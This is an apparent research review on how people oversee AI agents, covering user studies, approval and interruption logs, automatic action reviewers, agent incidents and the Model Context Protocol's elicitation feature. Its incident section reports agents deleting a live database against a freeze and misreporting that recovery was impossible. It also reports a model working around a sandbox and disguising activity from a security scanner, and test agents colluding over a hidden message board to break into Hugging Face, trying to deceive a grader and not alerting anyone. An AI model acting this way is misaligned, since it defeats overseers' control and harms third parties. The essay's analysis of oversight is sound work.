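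Some participants had doubts but didn't act on them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust the agent anyway. Others changed their idea of a good result as they went. One noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and considered that good enough, so users don't always see an error where the researchers do.

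In the second study, participants checked finished runs and couldn't intervene. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and always kept the full record available:

| Summary | What it shows | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 391 seconds |
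| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | Requirements, ticked if met, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. The specification directs attention to the requirements the answer had to meet. But participants used each kind of summary on a different set of three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. They also spent the most time on the specification and went back to the full record more often when using it.

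The third study is a better comparison. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with the original display and four with a new one, which linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. They report that accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which they don't regard as a meaningful improvement. The averages in their results also imply the counts in the first two rows below:

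| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants therefore caught no more errors with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. Those who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, while those who missed one were more confident that the answer was right. With only 12 participants, both differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

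The design may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it met a requirement. They suspect these ticks reassured people, much as the red bar swayed the nurses in the Ohio State experiment. The display made the agent's reasoning easier to follow but added no independent evidence about the result.

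These participants knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and they could search the web or redo the task themselves. The researchers think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. Someone who glances at an agent between other tasks would therefore probably catch fewer than the roughly half of wrong answers caught here, although people may take more care when their own money is involved.

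Some of the participants' suggestions would add information that a list of actions leaves out: what the agent had looked for and not found, which other sources it could have used, and where it had chosen between several reasonable options. In the aquarium task, a note such as "youth price not found, estimated" next to the answer would have been more useful than another screenshot. The interface could show this only if the agent had recorded that the price was an estimate.

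### Measuring whether an agent feels cooperative

Many studies of interfaces ask users what they thought of the system. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires to make such ratings more consistent. One of them, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, is based directly on joint activity theory. Its 14 statements cover qualities such as observability, reliability and directability, and people rate their agreement from 1 to 6. One statement is "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve."

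The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the sense of being a team, the person's contribution and their partner's. It is meant for relationships that develop over repeated work, but people can also fill it in after a single session.

Attig and colleagues tested the scales with 409 people. In the first study, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints. Each student played with a human, with a program that followed rules taken from human play, and with a program that had learned its own style. The average cooperativity ratings for these partners were 4.1, 3.7 and 2.4, in that order. In the other two studies, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 Tesla drivers rated the car's trip planner using only the cooperativity scale.

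The cooperativity scale was highly consistent and clearly separated the two programs. The gap between the human and the better program is harder to interpret. The researchers told students which partners were human before the questionnaire, so expectations about people and machines could have affected the ratings. The three statements about the person's own contribution were much less consistent with each other than the other statements on the teaming scale.

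Attig and colleagues say that the scales measure the experience of cooperation rather than its outcomes. The two can differ because people rate an agent on what they have noticed. An agent that clearly but wrongly reports that it has finished a job will seem observable until someone finds the error. Similarly, the new display in the third error-finding study raised people's confidence but did not help them catch more wrong answers. Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which displays they found useful. In the second study, they ranked the full record last by preference but first for helping them check an answer.

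Conversely, an agent that questions an instruction or holds up work until someone checks a doubtful figure may irritate users but prevent a serious mistake.

Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may stop using a system they dislike. Nine of the 12 Magentic-UI participants found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain, 2025) proposes measuring joint performance by the time and effort people spend on checking and correcting, how well the person and agent cope together with changed conditions, and whether they do better together than either would alone. A researcher could collect both ratings and performance data in one experiment by planting errors in an agent's work and asking people to rate the system before telling them which errors they had missed.

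## What usage data show about approvals and interruptions

The interface studies followed people for about an hour, whereas usage logs cover months of ordinary work and can show how people's habits change as they get used to an agent. The largest published analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the API that other developers use to build on its models. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

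### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

Anthropic found that interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

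An agent can also stop of its own accord to ask something. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Human interruptions also increased with complexity, but more slowly. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude can partly recognise when it is uncertain, though it acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping:

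| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
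| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About 37% of interruptions corrected the agent or changed its task. Another 31% happened because the agent was slow or excessive, or because the user was ready to take over. The 9% interruption rate therefore overstates how often people redirect the agent in the middle of a turn.

Independent data show a different balance between questions and interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 18,000 sessions from the public collection of the same name. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Part of the difference may come from how questions are counted. Anthropic's categories include requests for test results and passwords, whereas Baumann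 and colleagues seem to count uses of a dedicated tool for asking questions.

In SWE-chat, developers mostly redirected the agent after a turn had ended. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. When a turn lasts less than a minute, developers usually lose little by waiting for it to finish. These developers were early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

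### Do experienced users monitor more actively?

Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but rising averages for automatic approval and interruption don't show that the same people do both. Even among users who had reached 750 sessions, more than half of sessions may have run without full automatic approval, and the extra interruptions could have come from those sessions.

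The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic's analysis covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Heavy users of Cursor, a rival coding tool, also work differently from typical ones. The company reports that 81% of its power users used subagents, which take on part of another agent's work, compared with 15% of users in the middle band.

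Harder work could produce the same pattern, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people interrupt more on complex tasks. Longer turns also give them more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that each prompt set off about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If turns grew that much with experience, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would mean a fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133. This is only an illustration, because expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but it shows that counting interruptions per action instead of per turn could reverse the trend.

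Finally, people may turn on automatic approval because they are tired of the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Different data would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| People move from approval to monitoring | After switching to automatic approval, the same person interrupts more per minute of agent work on similar tasks |
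| Different users stay on | Long-term users already approved automatically and interrupted often in their first sessions |
| The work gets harder | The rise disappears among tasks of similar difficulty and length |
| People stop paying attention | The same person misses more planted errors as experience grows |

Anthropic could test the first three with logs it already holds. The fourth needs an experiment.

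"Monitoring" could also mean anything from constant watching to an occasional glance. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. However, participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) often looked for answers to specific questions and did not follow the agent's record continuously. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a page of customer testimonials, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to.

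Anthropic also compares its findings with use of its models through other developers' software, where 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones had some human involvement. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But the lower figure for complex tasks doesn't show that people were monitoring instead. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

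### How closely people read approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't by themselves prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic reviewer at OpenAI approved about 99% of the requests it checked, so a careful person might approve nearly as many.

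Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not protecting their own files, so developers who are might do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Unless Anthropic assigned its timing at random, those who reached 50 requests may have worked faster or less carefully from the start.

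Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans. In SWE-chat, the step that ends planning made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Plans are easier than single commands to check against the goal, but they may also be wrong more often, so the difference in rejection rates between plans and single commands doesn't measure only how closely people pay attention.

A permission request often gives the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these reports and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Because the study covers only reports of trouble, it can't show how often approval fails.

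Reviewing the finished code doesn't necessarily make up for hasty approvals. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, not significantly different. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards. This suggests that people who delegate more don't compensate by checking more, though the survey didn't test whether they interrupted more.

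*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Tracking the same people over time helps to rule out differences between users as an explanation for changes in behavior. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in each person's early period to 36.8% in the later one. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Meanwhile, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined.

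Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved, and a reviewer who finds less to object to will write fewer comments. They also studied reviewers of finished work, who have more time than someone facing a permission request.

### Letting software approve actions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to approval fatigue by having another model approve or reject actions. OpenAI illustrates its internal use with 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

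Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier model checks potentially risky actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

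Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed it was better than constant approval requests but pointed out that it still let 11% through. On an earlier set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, auto mode's classifier missed 17%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

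The company also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so some of the gap may exist because people use manual approval for riskier work.

Automatic review also addresses only some of the reasons people intervene. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% intervened over a risky or destructive command. In the original design of auto mode, the classifier didn't review edits inside the project folder, so it couldn't have stopped the agent repairing the checkout page from rewriting the payment code just before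 the sale.

These modes make automatic approval a poor measure of trust, because a person can now move to it without having decided to trust the agent more. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Cursor had also made automatic review its default by June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). In *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor user complained that a permission request included a box, already ticked, that turned on automatic review.

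Manual approval already let some actions run without review. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Some had written rules that let the agent run any Python program, which lets it do almost anything.

### Fewer interventions and more success

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement could easily have caused the drop in interventions, rather than the reverse, because a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes and people have less reason to step in. During those months, Anthropic also released new models and kept improving Claude Code, and its staff gained practice.

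The two figures also cover different work. The success rate is for the most difficult category of task, while the intervention figure is an average per session. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. To find out whether coordinating less helps, an experimenter would have to give people the same model and similar tasks, and randomly assign some of them to intervene less.

Anthropic's expertise study gives some reason to think that skilled intervention helps. It covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the particular task, so an experienced programmer could count as a beginner in an unfamiliar language.

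Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. Verification required evidence such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. In sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, among other things.

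This suggests that people need to understand a task to redirect an agent well, even when the controls are easy to use. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The study also didn't report how often experts interrupted.

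### Whether people stepped in at the right moment

None of these figures measures whether an intervention was well timed. Stopping an agent seconds after it misreads a request and stopping it after 200 edits each count as one interruption, and an interruption that should have happened but didn't isn't counted. Counts of the agent's questions have the same limits.

To measure timing, researchers could start with sessions in which someone eventually found a mistake. They would identify the step where the mistake began, when the user could first have seen it, and when somebody acted on it, then count the work that had to be redone. They could do this for some coding sessions using SWE-chat's public records, though developers may never have published work that went badly enough to abandon.

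The results might not apply outside software engineering. It accounts for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic observed through other developers' products, and people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for it. Programmers can run tests and often restore an earlier version, so they can let an agent continue and correct its mistakes later. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

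## Incident reports of agents acting beyond their instructions

Usage logs record when people stepped in, and incident reports add examples of what can happen when nobody steps in soon enough. Some reports also explain why the agent exceeded its instructions.

An agent may exceed its instructions because of a misunderstanding. Perhaps nobody stated the limit, it dropped out of the context window, or another instruction contradicted it. An agent may also disregard a limit, which here means only that it acts against a limit that appears in its own reasoning or messages. A clearer display or a well-timed question can clear up a misunderstanding but may do little about disregard, because the agent already has the information that an answer would supply. People then depend on software outside the agent to enforce limits, and on someone who can stop the agent.

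Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is the best evidence of which one happened. An explanation it gives afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the model generates it in reply to an accusation.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted the live database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), he had ordered a freeze on all changes. He also accused the agent of making up reports and user data, and of claiming that recovery was impossible.

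Lemkin had little to rely on except the agent's compliance. According to SaaStr, Replit applications at the time used one database for both testing and live customer data, and users had no planning mode that prevented the agent from making changes. The freeze therefore seems to have existed only as text in the conversation. When Lemkin learned of the deletion, he could only try to reverse it, and he seems to have believed the agent when it said that was impossible. The Stack pointed out, however, that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

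Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure" and wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show every proposed change first. This apparent confession came after the event and doesn't establish whether the freeze was still in the context window when the agent ran the command. The agent's false claim about recovery looks more like missing knowledge. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget. A restore button beside the conversation could have shown the user that recovery was possible without relying on the agent.

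Within 72 hours of the incident, Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and restrict the agent to the development ones by default. This protects live data whether an agent misunderstands a freeze or disregards it, so Replit didn't have to determine which had happened.

### A result posted to public GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company's staff were using on a limited, monitored basis. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to the company's Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants were to submit results as a public pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked external access,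 but the model spent an hour finding a way past the block and then posted the result publicly.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model. OpenAI doesn't say how it discovered the pull request, or whether anyone could have noticed the hour of attempts as it happened.

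The agent may have chosen GitHub over Slack because of a misunderstanding. Two sets of instructions conflicted, and whoever wrote "only to Slack" presumably assumed that this would override the contest's rules. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the restriction may have had less effect as the run went on. Asking "The contest rules call for a public submission. Should I make one?" would have settled the matter.

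The hour spent on the sandbox is harder to excuse. A new employee who found the company's network blocking an upload would probably ask whether the block was deliberate. Earlier models gave up at this point. The newer model may have treated the block as a fault to work around, or it may have recognized it as a prohibition. OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning that would show which.

In a second case, the evidence of disregard is much clearer. The same model was supposed to solve a problem but instead tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was checking for. It said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The user could have seen this and stopped the run, but only by reading the comments in time.

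OpenAI paused internal access to the model after such incidents. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, which addresses misunderstandings. To address disregard of instructions, it added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because a sequence of steps may be unacceptable even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

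OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on that machine, but it timed out before running. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

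### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent one known weakness in one program and asks it to exploit only that weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Wijk and Cotra work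 at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
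| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Staff replaced the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
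| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the attack ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to it. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not who was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. It could influence the agents only by cutting off their access, which it did on 13 July. Most had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

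OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run on 27 June. By then one team had seen the message board, and responders had linked it to ExploitGym, but the people in charge of incident response hadn't connected these facts. This was a breakdown of common ground among people, and a better view of any one agent might not have prevented it. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

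### What the agents had registered

Wijk and colleagues read transcripts in which agents often noted that they were acting outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators checked for this in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say how many agents reasoned this way, but they found none that took the attack to be part of the assignment. The transcripts contradict an early report by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have considered the work cheating.

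No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some are impossible to solve in the permitted way. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had inferred from a published paper about the test that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted those answers for full marks. Instead, they spent the next days trying to deceive the nonexistent grader, and most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about it.

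Telling the agents how the grading really worked might therefore have prevented the break-in, but it would also have given them an easier way to cheat. They knew what OpenAI allowed but were wrong about how it would check their work. OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests why knowing the limits had so little effect. When tools were missing or tasks were broken, the model had sometimes earned reward by getting around its restrictions, and this became more common as one of the training runs went on.

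None of the agents alerted a person. A scan of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and one noted that there was no user to notify. Others raised the problem on the message board instead. A clear way to report trouble, or to declare a task impossible, might have helped in a few of these cases.

The agents gave each other notice and accepted each other's direction, much as partners in joint activity do, but they did not do so with the people responsible for them. They handed over notes when their runs were ending and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other's work. One asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied.

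Their disregard of limits also depended on the setting. OpenAI removes some safeguards in such tests to measure what a model can do. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the company used ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. This suggests that an agent that disregards a limit in one setup may respect it in another, but because OpenAI changed the harness and instructions together, the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

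After the incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and restricted its test systems' network access. It extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also setting out who has the authority to pause a run, which is directly relevant to the decision of 27 June. The company estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

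### Who investigates, and what they leave out

The affected customer publicised the Replit deletion, OpenAI chose to disclose the GitHub post, and Hugging Face announced its break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Harmful cases get the attention, and an agent that oversteps without causing damage may never appear in a report.

Even the independent investigation depended on the developer. OpenAI set the dates it covered, supplied the transcripts and could redact the published text. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They say they point out every redaction that affected their conclusions. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions.

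They had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, the model's summary did not make clear that another agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Such summaries may have made the agents they described look better than they were.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover either question, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

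None of these reports gives the rate at which agents act beyond their instructions. In the Hugging Face incident, over 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did had often been looking for a way to cheat when they found it. OpenAI's replay after the GitHub incident was similarly limited because it covered only a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved.

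## How the Model Context Protocol asks a person for input

An instruction typed into the conversation did not protect the live database in the Replit incident. A tool that requests a person's input before it acts can provide a firmer check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard that began at Anthropic, specifies how AI applications connect to outside tools and data. It includes human-in-the-loop primitives, which are message types or task states for obtaining a person's input or decision. The main one is elicitation, which lets a tool server request information from the user.

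### Host, client, server and tool

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent, and it includes the harness. A server is a program that offers tools. An online shop's server might offer one tool for searching customer records and another for deleting them. The host can run several clients at once inside it, and each client manages the connection to one server.

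The person normally deals only with the host. A server's question reaches her only if the client accepts it and the host displays it.

The model chooses which tools to call, and the Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a call. Its specification uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations that developers can depart from with good reason, and "may" for options.

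An approval gate in the host appears before the call, so it can show only what the model has requested, such as permission to run `delete_records`. Elicitation happens after the server has received the call, so the question can include what the server has found, which gives a person much more information for the decision, as in "Delete 214 customers? 9 still have store credit."

### From forms to retries

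The Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced elicitation in its revision of 18 June 2025. The server describes a short form and the client displays it. In the current version, a form can contain only text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices. This makes forms easy for clients to display, but the server can't include a table of the records it is about to delete and has to describe them in the accompanying message.

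Answers entered in a form pass through the client, so a password could end up in a log or in the model's context window. Servers must not use forms to request passwords, access keys or payment details. The revision of 25 November 2025 therefore added URL mode, in which the client shows the person a web address and, if she agrees, opens the page outside the model's view so she can sign in or pay there. In URL mode, "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page, and the client isn't told directly whether she finished.

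The specification also describes an attack on this mode. Alice has a server generate a link for connecting an outside account, then tricks Bob into opening it. Bob thinks he is connecting his own account, but the server attaches his authorisation to Alice's account. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who completes the page is the one who started the request.

Until the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, a server sent its question while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server and may send each request to a different one. The revision replaced the open call with multi round-trip requests, in which the server ends the call by returning a question and the client makes the call again with the answer.

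Supabase, a database company, says in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement that elicitation was hard to support under the old design. It plans to use it to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

### A deletion, message by message

Suppose a shop's customer accounts manager asks an agent to remove customers who haven't ordered since 2020. The messages in this example follow the format in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*.

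1. **Call.** The client sends a `tools/call` request, numbered 1, with the tool's name and the condition "no order since 2020". The request also lists the kinds of question that the client supports.
2. **Question.** The server finds 214 matching customers, nine of whom still have store credit. It deletes nothing yet and returns a result marked `input_required`, which contains its question and some saved state. Request 1 is now over.
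3. **Answer.** The client shows the manager the question and identifies the server that sent it. She chooses to keep the customers with store credit and submits the form.
4. **Retry.** The client sends the original call again, numbered 2, with her answer and an exact copy of the saved state.
5. **Result.** The server checks the state, deletes 205 records and returns the outcome.

Without its outer wrapper, the message in step 2 might look like this:

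```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Delete 214 customers? 9 still have store credit.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "include_credit": {
              "type": "boolean",
              "title": "Also delete customers with store credit",
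              "default": false
            }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "saved state, which the client must not read"
}
```

The saved state lets any copy of the server handle the retry, even if it didn't receive the first call. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate announcement, a server sends the question "Delete 3 files?" with a saved state that decodes to a step number and the names of the three files. If the shop's server saved only the condition, rather than a list of the matching customers, and searched again on the retry, it could delete customers the manager hadn't approved.

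The state in that example is only encoded, so a faulty or malicious client could replace the file names. Under the final rules, a server must protect any state that affects what it does, for instance with a cryptographic signature, and reject altered state.

If a client hasn't declared support for elicitation, the server must not send it the question. The server's developer then has to decide whether the tool should delete nothing or go ahead without asking.

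### Accepting, declining and cancelling

The client can return one of three responses to an elicitation:

| Response | What happened | Suggested reaction by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The person submitted the form or agreed to open the web page | Use the answer |
| Decline | The person explicitly refused | Offer an alternative, for example |
| Cancel | The person closed the question without choosing, or the page failed to load | Ask again later, for example |

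Separating the last two is useful because a person who closes a window hasn't made a decision. In the memory experiments described earlier, agents often recorded an unanswered proposal as an agreement. A server that follows this scheme can avoid that mistake.

A person who declines a request normally can't give a reason. If the manager would rather archive the customers than delete them, she can refuse, but she can't say why in the form unless the server's developer has provided a field for it. Some people who tried Magentic-UI wanted this kind of third option, besides accepting or refusing.

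The manager's answer also goes to the server, and the specification doesn't require the client to add it to the model's context window. If the tool's final result is just "done", the agent may report that all 214 customers were deleted. The server can avoid this by including in the result what she chose and how many records it deleted.

### How a retry can repeat an action

The retry is a new request, so the server may run the tool from the beginning. If the tool emails all the customers a closing notice before it asks the manager to confirm, the retry could send the email again. The server's developer can prevent this by having the tool ask first, or by recording in the saved state that the emails have been sent.

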